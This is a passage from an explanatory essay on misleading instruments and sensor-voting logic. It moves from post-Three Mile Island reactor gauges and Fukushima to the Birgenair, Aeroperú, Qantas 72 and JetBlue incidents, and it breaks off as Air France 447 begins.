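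TMI-2 had no gauge at all for water in the reactor vessel, and this instrument took the longest to arrive. In 1980 the NRC's staff found that they could not accept any of the proposed methods until the manufacturers had finished developing them, and they moved the deadline for new instruments to January 1982. In November 1982 the Commission decided that pressurised water reactors needed a system to track the amount of coolant, along with better subcooling meters and core thermometers, according to the NRC's *Input to SSER for Comanche Peak Units 1 and 2*. *Effectiveness of Core Exit Thermocouple (CET) Indication in Accident Management* (Nakamura and Tóth, 2011) describes the resulting list of instruments as a standard for upgrading existing plants.

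A vessel gauge is hard to build because a core can lose its cooling in two different ways. While the pumps run, they can drive a froth of steam and water past the fuel, which may still cool it. When they stop, the froth separates and the water settles at a level that may be below the top of the fuel, as happened at Three Mile Island. The NRC wanted an indication that worked in both conditions. Many gauges measure the amount of water by a difference in pressure, which moving water disturbs. At one plant in 1988, the indicator pulsated between 85 and 90% whenever the main pumps were running.

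Other requirements dealt with the containment building. Operators at TMI-2 had misread the water in the sump and dismissed the pressure spike from the hydrogen explosion. NUREG-0737 called for a continuous display of containment pressure up to three times the design pressure for a concrete building and four times for steel, a gauge covering up to 600,000 gallons of water, and a hydrogen monitor. The monitor did not have to run in normal operation, but it had to provide readings within 30 minutes of the start of emergency injection. With it, the people who heard the thud would have had reason to expect an explosion and would have found it harder to blame a ventilation damper.

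### Displays and control rooms

The safety parameter display system was meant to deal with the flood of alarms. It is a computer screen that gathers a few quantities, such as those for core cooling and containment, so that a crew can quickly judge whether the plant is safe. Its readings come from the plant's sensors, so it adds no independent measurement, and its software can introduce errors of its own.

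The NRC also had every commercial plant in the country review its control room against guidelines on human factors, the study of how equipment suits the people who use it. The reviews covered faults like the placement of the drain tank gauges behind the main panel and the paper tag that hid a light. Fixing such faults can make indications easier to see, but it does not correct false ones.

At TMI-2, nobody noticed for eight minutes that the feedwater valves were closed. The NRC's *Task I.D* considered a system that would show when someone had disabled safety equipment. Staff put the cost at about $644,500 per plant and assumed that the system would reduce operator error by about 2% on average. They admitted that the value of the estimate depended heavily on the 2%, which was a guess. They ranked the issue as medium priority and closed it with no new requirement, so the system never became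 compulsory for plants already in service.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before 1979, each type of accident, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam pipe, had its own emergency procedure, so the crew had to diagnose the accident before they knew what to do. A crew that misdiagnosed it would use the wrong procedure, and a combination of faults might have no procedure.

The NRC required plant owners to redo their accident analysis and rewrite their procedures, and customers of the reactor manufacturers did much of this work together. The new procedures start from symptoms. The crew checks whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether the core is covered and its water is below boiling, whether the steam generators are taking away heat, and whether the containment is intact. The procedures give separate actions for restoring each function, whatever caused the trouble.

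In April 1979 the NRC told owners of B&W reactors that if emergency injection started automatically because of low pressure, the crew should normally leave it running for at least 20 minutes and until the loop water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. A rising pressurizer level was no longer a reason to stop. In the first hour at Three Mile Island the loop water was at about its boiling point, so a crew following this rule would have left the pumps on. The core would have stayed covered even if the operators had still believed that the relief valve was shut.

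Procedures of this kind tolerate a wrong diagnosis because many different faults threaten the same few functions and call for the same response. A leaking valve, a cracked pipe and a broken pump seal all let water out, and in each case the crew first needs to replace the water. They still have to find the leak eventually, but they have more time. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, the crew tries to diagnose the accident and follows the procedure for it, while someone repeatedly checks a chart of the basic functions. If one of those functions is in serious danger, restoring it takes priority over that procedure.

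A procedure that tells the crew to act on a symptom such as the water level works only if the gauge is accurate. The procedures for boiling-water reactors, which make the turbine's steam inside the reactor vessel, include instructions for flooding the vessel if the crew cannot determine the level. Those instructions cover a gauge that has obviously failed, but not one that gives a plausible wrong number.

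Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, lost all its feedwater on 9 June 1985. The relief valve opened three times and did not close properly after the third. According to the NRC's inquiry, an operator closed the block valve as a precaution without knowing that the relief valve had stuck. At Three Mile Island in 1979, that step had taken more than two hours. But the safety parameter display at Davis-Besse was out of service, and the crew had difficulty telling that both steam generators had boiled dry, the symptom that called for a last-resort method of cooling the core. The shift supervisor held off because he expected feedwater to return shortly. It did, and the core was unharmed. The procedure did not require the crew to diagnose the accident, but they still had to recognise the symptom and be willing to act on it.

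### Did the repairs work?

No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. US reactors had run for a little over 400 years in total by then, and they have run for more than 4,000 since. At a constant rate of one meltdown in 400 years, about ten more would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 20,000.

This is good evidence that something improved, though one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the true rate had always been one in 4,000 years, the chance of an accident in the first 400 would have been about 10%, and the chance of none in the next 4,000 about 37%. A history like the real one would therefore be unlikely but not absurd even if nothing had improved. The count also cannot show how much of any improvement came from the instruments rather than from better training, maintenance and sharing of experience between plants.

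The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) reports that its staff visited six plants in mid-1985 to check their safety parameter displays. Five of the plants had declared their displays operational, but two of those five displays did not work. At three of the six plants, the staff found invalid data or alarms that could mislead, usually because nobody had updated the software after a change to the plant. Someone at one plant told them, "The system has never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure." At another, people outside the control room routinely changed what the screen showed without telling the crew.

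Some operators said they would never use the display, and NRC staff thought operators who avoided it were justified. Ignoring the display probably limited the harm, since operators still had their ordinary gauges, but it also meant the plants had paid for a device that would be useless in an emergency.

By 1988 the NRC had done about 50 audits. *Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective by an NRC employee in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that about 70% of the displays that owners had declared operational missed at least one basic requirement. The audits uncovered no serious safety concerns, and a display could fail for a fairly small omission, so the 70% does not measure how many displays would have misled anyone. Around 1990 the NRC had to reopen the item at 18 reactors where it had recorded the work as finished, after their owners gave fuller answers. The repair records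 had the same weakness as the valve light at TMI-2, because people took an owner's declaration that the work was done to mean that the display worked.

### The level gauges in boiling-water reactors

Boiling-water reactors had always had water-level gauges, but in the early 1990s engineers found that these could read too high. The gauge compares the weights of two columns of water. One is the water in the reactor vessel. The other is a pipe beside it, the reference leg, which a small pot of condensing steam keeps full. The gauge measures the difference in pressure between the bottoms of the two columns, and the fuller the vessel, the smaller the difference. If the reference leg has height *H* and the water in the vessel stands at height *h*, then, leaving aside differences in density,

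difference in pressure = *k*(*H* − *h*), where *k* is the pressure per foot of water

The gauge knows *H*, measures the difference and works out *h*. Now suppose that the reference leg loses *d* feet of water. The difference shrinks by *kd*, and the gauge attributes this to a fuller vessel:

indicated level = *h* + *d*

Every foot lost from the reference leg adds a foot to the reading. The error always points in the dangerous direction.

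Gas could push water out of the reference leg. Hydrogen and oxygen collected in the pot, dissolved in the leg's water, and came out of solution when the pressure dropped. In 1992, the NRC warned plant owners about this effect during rapid drops in pressure. In January 1993, during an ordinary shutdown at a plant in Washington State, one water-level channel read about 32 inches too high and took about two hours to recover. The existing channels all had reference legs, so the same fault could affect all of them, although the amount of gas in each could differ.

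The NRC then required owners to change their equipment. Many installed a system that feeds a trickle of gas-free water into the reference leg to keep it full. Later in 1993 the NRC warned them about this system too, because closing the wrong valve while the water was flowing could raise the pressure in the leg and send false signals to the systems that protect the reactor.

Regulatory Guide 1.97 had proposed thermocouples in the cores of boiling-water reactors, with the stated purpose of providing a diverse indication of water level. Their readings would not depend on the reference leg. According to the NRC's *TMI Action Plan II.F.2 (NUREG-0737)* (1981), the staff were still developing their position on where the thermocouples should go. The plants never installed them, and the 2015 petition still requested temperature sensors in these cores.

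### Fukushima, March 2011

All of these instruments needed electricity. Regulatory Guide 1.97 calls for reliable power supplies, with batteries where even a momentary interruption would matter. On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and, at Unit 1, the batteries. The operators lost their lights and nearly all their instrument readings at the same time.

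Unit 1 was an old boiling-water reactor with two isolation condensers, tanks of water that cool the reactor's steam and return it as water without a pump. The operators had been opening and closing a valve to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and the valve happened to be closed when the tsunami struck. The control panel lights that showed the positions of the condensers' valves had gone dark. American guidance would not have helped, since it called for the same kind of indicator.

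The condensers had also shut off automatically. Their control circuit was designed to close the valves if it detected a broken pipe, and to do the same if it lost power, which was supposed to be the safe choice. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, concluded in its interim report of December 2011 that the condensers had lost almost all their function when the power failed. The site's emergency centre still believed for hours that they were working.

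There were clues to the contrary. The level gauge briefly worked again before 5 p.m. and showed the water falling. At about 5:15, engineers in the emergency centre estimated that the water would reach the top of the fuel in an hour. At 6:18, some valve lights came back on and showed valves closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, but the steam soon stopped. They closed one valve again because they feared the condenser had run out of water, and the emergency centre did not learn that they had done so.

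At 9:19 p.m. workers restored power to the level gauge, and it read 200 millimetres above the top of the fuel. Over the next hour the reading rose to more than 500. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later calculated that the fuel had been exposed since about 6:10 p.m., very close to the engineers' estimate, and that damage had begun by about 7 p.m. The most likely explanation is that the hot containment had boiled water out of the reference leg, so *d* in the formula above was increasing. The NRC had written to American owners about this effect in 1984. When TEPCO's workers recalibrated the gauge in May 2011, they found the water more than five metres below the top of the fuel, which is about four metres long.

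The staff might have caught the error by asking how a reactor that was due to uncover its fuel at 6:15 could have more water at 9:19. But they thought the condensers were working, which would have explained it. Near midnight, a reading of very high pressure in the containment persuaded the site's director, Masao Yoshida, that they were not. The committee criticised the delay. A true reading at 9:19 would have come too late to prevent fuel damage, but it could have led staff to start getting water into the reactor sooner.

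The spent fuel pools had the opposite problem, since operators had no reading at all. Unit 4 was shut down for maintenance and its whole core was in the pool. When its building exploded on 15 March, nobody could tell whether the pool still held water. The next day the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that the pool was dry, and the US government advised Americans to stay at least 50 miles from the plant. The pool had water throughout, and the hydrogen that exploded had come from Unit 3 through shared ventilation pipes. Concern about the pool had drawn attention and equipment away from reactors that were melting.

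In March 2012 the NRC issued order EA-12-051, which required American plants to install reliable level instruments in their spent fuel pools. The instruments have to distinguish three levels that bear on operators' decisions: enough water for the normal cooling system, enough to shield a person standing beside the pool, and enough to cover the fuel but too little to delay adding more. Each pool needs a primary and a backup channel, with power that does not depend on the plant's normal supplies. The power requirement is a more important lesson from Fukushima than the backup channel, because additional channels on the same batteries would have lost power together.

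The NRC was less demanding about instruments for the reactors themselves. The fifth revision of its Regulatory Guide 1.97, *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), adds measurements that operators may need after the fuel has started to melt. Under this revision, existing plants can keep using the older guidance as long as the basis of their licence stays the same.

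### Perrow's argument and the replies

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the President's Commission, gave a reason to doubt repairs like these. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for recovery. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Safety devices add parts, and therefore more interactions. He thought some systems, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep.

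Much in the record supports him. The valve light at TMI-2 was installed as a fix after an earlier failure. The fix for the gauges in boiling-water reactors introduced a new source of false signals. At Fukushima Unit 1, a feature meant to contain a broken pipe shut off the only cooling system that could run without power.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, replied to Perrow in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001). He pointed out that Perrow's theory seems to apply to few accidents. He argued that even Three Mile Island, its leading example, wasn't a normal accident, because management failures explain it, including the neglected warnings after Davis-Besse. Perrow had wanted to take the blame off the operators, and Hopkins thought his own explanation did this just as well.

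Hopkins's argument about 1979 is stronger than Perrow's. Dunn, at B&W, had foreseen the accident, so it was not beyond anyone's understanding. A defender of Perrow could answer, fairly in general, that large organisations receive many warnings and that it is easy to pick out the right one afterwards. But Dunn was writing about an event that had already happened, and the change he wanted would have cost little.

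Fukushima also involved both confusion over equipment and ignored warnings. The independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible. TEPCO and the regulators could have had generators and batteries moved to higher ground without understanding the condensers. Perrow acknowledged in a 2011 article on Fukushima that ignored warnings and failed regulation were common in recent disasters, but he still thought that some systems could not be made safe.

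His point about added devices is more convincing as a warning to designers than as a prediction. A valve detector or a pool gauge has few connections to anything else, and an operator can compare it with other evidence. The safety parameter displays, which depended on software, the plant's other sensors and people remembering to update them, caused much more trouble. The isolation condensers' closing circuit was simpler than any of those displays, but its designers had not allowed for an accident in which the power failed and no pipe had broken.

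## Airliner sensor checks from 1996 to Qantas Flight 72

A reactor crew may have hours to work out that a gauge is wrong, but an aircraft flying too slowly can stall within seconds. Airliners therefore carry several copies of each important instrument, and on newer models computers continuously compare their readings.

### How an airliner senses the air

An airliner gets its speed and altitude from air pressure. A pitot probe, a small tube that faces forward, catches the oncoming air and measures its total pressure. Static ports, small holes flush with the side of the fuselage, measure the pressure of the surrounding air. Static pressure falls as the aircraft climbs, so it gives the altitude. The difference between the two pressures gives the speed:

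speed = √(2 × (total pressure − static pressure) ÷ air density)

Cockpit airspeed indicators always assume sea-level air density. At altitude they therefore show less than the aircraft's true speed, but the reading is a good guide to how much lift the wings can produce, because the reading and the lift both depend on the same pressure difference.

An airliner measures its angle of attack with a vane on the side of the nose that lines up with the airflow. On the Airbus A330, the type flown on Qantas 72, the angle is usually 2° to 3° in cruise. Most airliners don't display it to the pilots, but their computers use it to estimate how close the wing is to a stall.

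With only two sets of sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which set is wrong, so airliners carry three. The third set helps only if a person or computer compares the readings.

### Two accidents in 1996

Birgenair Flight 301, a Boeing 757, took off from Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic on the night of 6 February 1996. The aircraft had been parked for some time, and something, probably an insect nest, had blocked the captain's pitot probe. The captain noticed during the take-off run that his airspeed indicator wasn't working, but he continued. During the climb the indicator seemed to recover.

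A fully blocked probe traps air at the pressure of the airport while the static pressure outside falls as the aircraft climbs, so the indicated speed depends on height, whatever the aircraft's real speed. At 5,000 feet, the outside air is about 2.5 psi below sea-level pressure and the indicator reads about 315 knots. At 7,000 feet, it reads about 365 knots. Pilots normally lose speed by raising the nose, but this makes the aircraft climb and increases the false reading.

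The autopilot, using the captain's data, raised the nose. The first officer's indicator showed about 200 knots and falling, and the standby indicator was also working, so the crew could have outvoted the captain's indicator two to one. But the captain concluded that both main indicators were wrong. An overspeed warning from the same blocked probe persuaded him to reduce power. The stall warning that followed came from the angle-of-attack sensors and was correct, but the crew did not recover, and all 189 people on board died.

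On 2 October 1996 another Boeing 757, Aeroperú Flight 603, left Lima at night. A maintenance worker had taped over static ports for cleaning and left the tape on. The pilots' altitude and speed readings were wrong, and warnings that the plane was flying too fast and too slowly sounded together. The crew knew their instruments were unreliable, so they asked the air traffic controller for their altitude, and he told them 9,700 feet.

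A controller's radar measures an aircraft's position independently, but the altitude on the screen comes from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that transmits the altitude calculated on board. When the pilots asked the controller to check their altitude, they received their own false reading back. The aircraft was close to the sea, and its ground proximity warnings were correct. They used a radio altimeter, which measures height independently by bouncing a signal off the surface below. The controller's answer was probably worse than no answer, because it gave the crew a reason to doubt those warnings. A wing struck the water, and all 70 people on board died.

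### Qantas 72: contradictory alarms

The A330 automates the comparison that the Birgenair crew failed to make. Its three air data inertial reference units each take readings from separate vanes and pressure sensors and send their results to the flight control computers. Each unit has an air data part, which calculates speed, altitude and angle of attack, and an inertial part, which tracks the aircraft's position and attitude with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Unit 1 normally feeds the captain's display and unit 2 the first officer's. Unit 3 is a spare for either pilot, and the aircraft also has a standby instrument.

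Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather, with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40:26 p.m. unit 1 began to send spikes among its correct values. Each spike was a wrong value that lasted less than a second. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. According to the ATSB, the crew received at least ten stall warnings, seven overspeed warnings and 22 caution chimes in the next two minutes. The warnings contradicted each other and stopped almost as soon as they began, some before the synthetic voice had finished the word "stall".

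The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, while the first officer's display and the standby instrument were steady. He correctly concluded that his display was unreliable and flew by the other two. This didn't protect the aircraft, because his choice of display had no effect on the data the flight control computers used. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends requests to these computers, which move the control surfaces and can override the pilot to prevent a stall.

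At 12:42:27 the computers moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that control pitch, by about 10° in the nose-down direction. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizontal. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Anyone unrestrained in the middle of the cabin briefly fell towards the ceiling with about four-fifths of the force of normal gravity, and the force was probably greater at the back.

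At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, including nine crew members. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The crew then began working through the fault messages on a central screen. One of these reported a fault in the inertial part of unit 1, and the on-screen procedure was to switch the captain's inertial data to unit 3. They did so, but the air data part of unit 1, which showed no fault light, kept sending spikes. At 12:45:08, while they were still dealing with messages, the nose dropped again, this time to 3.5° below the horizontal, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

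The pilots could have switched off the air data part of unit 1 with an overhead push-button. Unit 3 detected a problem with unit 1 and sent a message calling for this step, which first appeared at 1:13 p.m., half an hour after the first pitch-down. Investigators could not determine how long the message stayed on the screen, which by then was constantly scrolling.

The crew had also telephoned the airline's maintenance staff in Sydney by satellite. At 1:10 p.m. the staff said that unit 1 seemed to be common to the faults. Like the controller in Lima, they were relying on messages from the aircraft, some of which were false. But they looked for what the messages had in common, which was more informative than any single message. They could not explain the conflicting information about the elevators, though, and they recommended only switching off one of the flight control computers, which made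 no difference. The captain flew by hand on standby instruments and landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, at 1:32 p.m.

### How an altitude became an angle

The spikes' values repeated, which gave investigators a clue. The flight data recorder stored the false angles of attack from unit 1 as 50.625°, 16.875° or 5.625°, most often 50.625°.

Each unit sends a reading as 32 bits. Eight form a label that identifies the quantity, up to 19 hold the value, two carry the validity flag, and the rest identify the source and check for transmission errors. The meaning of a value bit depends on the label. The highest bit stands for 32,768 feet if the label is altitude and 45° if it is angle of attack. The bit three places lower stands for an eighth as much, 4,096 feet or 5.625°.

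The aircraft was at 37,000 feet. The two largest parts of that number in binary are 32,768 and 4,096, and under the angle-of-attack label the same two digits mean

45° + 5.625° = 50.625°

The remaining 136 feet are in smaller digits that the recorder did not keep for angle of attack. The first spike of 16.875° came when the aircraft was descending through 12,492 feet. This altitude also matches, because 8,192 + 4,096 feet corresponds to 11.25° + 5.625°. Later spikes of 16.875° did not follow the altitude, but 88% of the false values for Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, matched it exactly.

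The ATSB concluded that the unit's main processor had been combining the value of one quantity with the label of another. Many of the spikes were therefore probably correct values with the wrong label. The unit still flagged them as valid, so other systems had to detect the error.

### The gap after 1.2 seconds

The flight control computers didn't rely on the flags alone. They compared the three angles of attack every 40 milliseconds, or 25 times a second, and followed these rules:

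1. If a value differs from the middle one by more than a set threshold for over a second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. For controlling the aircraft, use the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how quickly this average can change.
3. If unit 1 or unit 2 departs from the middle value by more than the threshold, ignore both and hold the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
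4. When the hold ends, take the average of the current values from units 1 and 2 for one sample, without comparing them with unit 3 and without limiting the change. Then return to normal operation.

These rules handled nearly every fault. If unit 1 had jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computers would have rejected it after one second, before the hold ran out. A single short spike would have ended during the hold, and further spikes during the hold would also have had no effect. The unit had also failed in September 2006, producing spurious stall warnings for half an hour with no reported effect on the aircraft's path.

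The exception was a spike present when the hold ended. The following sequence uses the values from the first pitch-down, but the length of the first spike and the reading from unit 3 are assumptions.

| Time after the first spike | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (hold starts) |
| 0.2 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
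| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | starts to fall slowly from 26° |

At 1.2 seconds the calculation was

(50.6° + 2.3°) ÷ 2 = 26.45°

A true angle of 26° would have meant the wing was stalling, and two automatic protections responded. One prevents stalls and could move the elevators by up to 4° in those conditions. The other counteracts the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, and could add 6°. Together they account for the 10° elevator movement on the flight recorder. Airbus's simulations reproduced this movement when the second spike lasted about 400 milliseconds beyond the end of the hold.

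The limit on the rate of change was meant to stop a false value from moving the average too fast. But the false value had already entered through the one sample that the limit did not cover, so the limit instead slowed the return to 2.3°. Both protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect.

A larger error would have done less harm. If the angle the computers used had gone above 30°, they would have switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection, and the elevators would have moved only 6°. That would have required a spike of more than 57.7° from unit 1.

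The aircraft had three primary flight control computers and three air data units. After the first pitch-down, fault checks in the computer that had commanded it detected a discrepancy, and another computer took over. But all the computers received the same data from unit 1 and used the same algorithm, and the nose went down again while the second computer was in charge. Although the extra computers protected the aircraft if one of them broke, they could not protect it against a flaw in the algorithm they shared.

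### Why the designers avoided the median

For most quantities, the A330's flight control computers used the median of the three values. The median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° is 2.3°, so this method would have excluded every spike from unit 1, including those 1.2 seconds apart.

The designers avoided the median because of where the vanes were. The vane for unit 1 is on the left side of the nose, and those for units 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When an aircraft slips sideways, the two sides can give different angles. Suppose the true angle is 3°, the left vane reads 1° and both right vanes read 5°. The median is 5°, because the two right vanes always form the majority. The average of units 1 and 2 is 3°, the true angle.

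This concern about common-cause failure was sensible. On a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, both right-hand values were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct value from the left. Airbus redesigned the algorithm in response, and the redesign included the 1.2-second hold.

Airbus judged 1.2 seconds to be the longest time the aircraft could safely use an old angle of attack while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take a fresh, unchecked reading before they could start another hold. Without that rule, a series of spikes could have left them using the same old value indefinitely.

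In its safety assessment, Airbus had predicted that an excessive angle-of-attack value could cause a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". But the only cause it identified was two units sending similar wrong values at the same time, and it calculated the chance of that as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had also considered spikes and runaway values from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could cope with them. It knew that angle-of-attack spikes happened on many flights, but it had seen only a very small number on any one flight.

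The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically working through every type of input to the algorithm, especially where it changed from one mode to another. It acknowledged that nobody can do this for a whole flight control system, but it seems to have been feasible here because the redesigned algorithm was a small part of the system and the flaw lay entirely in one such change of mode. Nobody outside the company was likely to do this analysis. European regulators told the inquiry that they would not generally look closely at a change of this kind unless it arose from a known or prominent problem.

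### How rare it was

The air data failure is known to have happened three times in over 128 million hours of operation. The pitch-down happened once in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 in 100 million hours. That met the certification requirement, which allowed a failure with "hazardous" effects, including serious injuries to a small proportion of the people on board, up to once in ten million flight hours.

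It probably did not meet Airbus's target, which was less than one in a billion. At that rate, the chance of seeing one such event in 28 million hours would have been under 3%. As with the record of reactor meltdowns, one event is not enough to establish the true rate, but the calculated probability had left out the way the failure actually happened.

The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds, but the computers would have rejected an erratic unit if a spike lasted more than one second. The other protection did not operate in the landing configuration or at low speed. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

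### What the self-tests missed

The unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had estimated that the built-in tests would detect 93.5% of all failures and 98.5% of those in the main processor's module. Several tests checked areas close to the fault but could not detect it.

One test continually sent a dummy pattern of ones and zeros through the unit's output circuits and read it back. This showed whether the circuits could transmit digits correctly, but not whether the processor had put the right number under the right label. Another kind of test checked whether values were within the permitted range, which for angle of attack was −40° to +90° and so included 50.6°. A third compared the angles of attack from all three units, but only during take-off.

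The most promising test compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. The two should be nearly equal in straight and level flight, so the test checked for a difference of 0.6° or more, which a spike of 50° would have easily exceeded. But the test could not run because it needed inertial data from the same unit, which had already flagged that data as invalid. Even if the test had run, it would only have produced a maintenance message that the pilots would not have seen.

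The unit also failed to store the fault messages that engineers would usually have read afterwards. It worked normally when they switched it off and on again, and extensive testing found nothing relevant. The same unit had failed on the same aircraft two years earlier.

### A cause nobody established

Northrop Grumman had made over 8,000 units of this model, and two of the three known failures involved the same unit. If every unit had been equally likely to fail, the chance of that happening would have been about 1 in 2,700. The third failure, on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, involved a unit with a similar serial number. The ATSB concluded that a hardware weakness in a small number of units was probably involved, but it could not identify the component.

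The three failures also happened within 760 kilometres of one another, not far from a naval radio station near Learmonth, which attracted much public interest. The investigators found it very unlikely that the station's signals caused the failures, because the signals at those locations were several orders of magnitude weaker than those the unit had withstood in testing. They also found that software errors, ordinary hardware faults, temperature, vibration and interference from other equipment on board were unlikely causes.

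The investigators could neither confirm nor rule out one remaining explanation, that a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Such particles constantly pass through the atmosphere and can change the data in a chip without damaging it. Units made after 2002 had circuits to detect and correct these changes, but the two that failed were older. Particle levels were not unusual on the three days in question, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because a single particle can be enough.

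### The repair

Airbus could repair the aircraft without knowing why the unit had failed. On 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, it sent airlines a new procedure. If the inertial part of any unit showed a fault, the crew were to switch off the air data part as well. This used the one indication that had been right on Qantas 72, a fault message about the inertial part. The message had reached the crew within seconds of the failure, which left them two minutes to act before the first pitch-down. Like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, the new procedure did not depend on the crew working out what had gone wrong.

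Airbus needed three versions to get the crew procedure right, according to the ATSB's record of the repairs, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. In December 2008 it added a step for cases where the crew pressed the buttons and the "off" lights did not come on. After the failure on the other Qantas aircraft later that month, it revised the procedure again, requiring crews to turn a separate selector to "off" as well so that no other system could use the faulty unit's data. European and Australian regulators made each version compulsory.

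The lasting fix was new software for the flight control computers. Qantas had installed an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009, and by the end of 2011 regulators had certified the final versions for all but one A330 and A340 model. The new algorithm still uses the average of units 1 and 2, which keeps the protection against sideslip, but it has no 1.2-second hold. It also monitors how consistent each unit's values are over time. If a unit's values are erratic, the computers reject its air data for the rest of the flight, and the aircraft no longer gives false stall warnings based on that unit's angle of attack.

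The old rules rejected a unit only if it was wrong for a full, continuous second, so one that kept returning to the right value could stay in use until the aircraft landed at Learmonth. The new rules treat that alternation itself as a fault. This works even when the cause is unknown, because it depends only on how the readings behave. It still needs the other two units to be right, so it would not help if ice or tape affected all three in the same way. Airbus also reviewed how its computers handled other quantities and found more weaknesses against repeated spikes, all minor and all in cases where one of the three units was already out of use.

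The ATSB reported that Northrop Grumman also modified the unit to better detect faults in the data it sends. Without knowing how the failure had happened, the company could do little to prevent it from happening again.

### The JetBlue pitch-down of 2025

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 on JetBlue Flight 1230 pitched down without a command from its pilots while cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark. This lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The pitch-down probably happened while control was passing from one elevator and aileron computer to another. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

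On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that, according to its analysis of a recent event, intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" on A320-family aircraft. The A320 does not use the algorithm that failed on Qantas 72, so this was a different fault with a similar effect. Airbus asked airlines to install software or hardware protection immediately on "a significant number" of the aircraft, which press reports put at about 6,000. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day.

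According to those reports, the remedy for most of the aircraft was restoring an earlier version of the computers' software, which took a few hours. If so, an update had probably made the computers more vulnerable, much as the 1991 redesign had introduced the flaw behind Qantas 72.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is leading the investigation, numbered ENG26LA004. Its summary, reposted in January 2026 as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), reported that Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified the design of the computers' software as "a possible contributing factor". The summary did not mention radiation. Investigators had sent the computers to Thales in France for examination and removed other components for testing, and the investigation was continuing.

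The two accounts are compatible, because radiation could have corrupted the data and the software could have failed to catch the error. But the radiation claim came from the aircraft's manufacturer, and the NTSB had not endorsed it by the time of that summary. It may be hard to confirm, since a particle can change a stored digit without damaging the chip. After a three-year investigation of Qantas 72, Australian investigators still could not tell whether a particle had been responsible.

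## Air France Flight 447, 2009: three speed sensors iced together

On Qantas 72, two of the three air data units gave correct data throughout, and better software could have relied on them. Less than eight months later, Air France Flight 447, also an Airbus A330, lost all three of its speed readings within about ten seconds. It had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Nobody knew what had happened in the cockpit until searchers raised the flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed, 3,900 metres down, in May 2011. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the sequence of events to the second, in UTC.

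### Four and a half minutes

At 2:02 a.m. the captain went to rest, as captains usually did on long flights, and left two co-pilots in charge. The co-pilot in the right seat, aged 32, was flying. He had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the co-pilot in the left seat had 4,479. They were at 35,000 feet in cloud, crossing the belt of storms near the equator. At about 2:08 they turned 12° left, probably to avoid echoes on the weather radar.

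Each of the aircraft's three pitot probes has an electric heater and drain holes. In very cold, high cloud, a probe can take in ice crystals faster than the heater and drains can clear them. The crystals build up inside the tube, with no ice on the outside. The measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure, and the indicated speed drops sharply. On Birgenair 301, the indicated speed had read too high. The blockage usually clears on its own in a minute or two.

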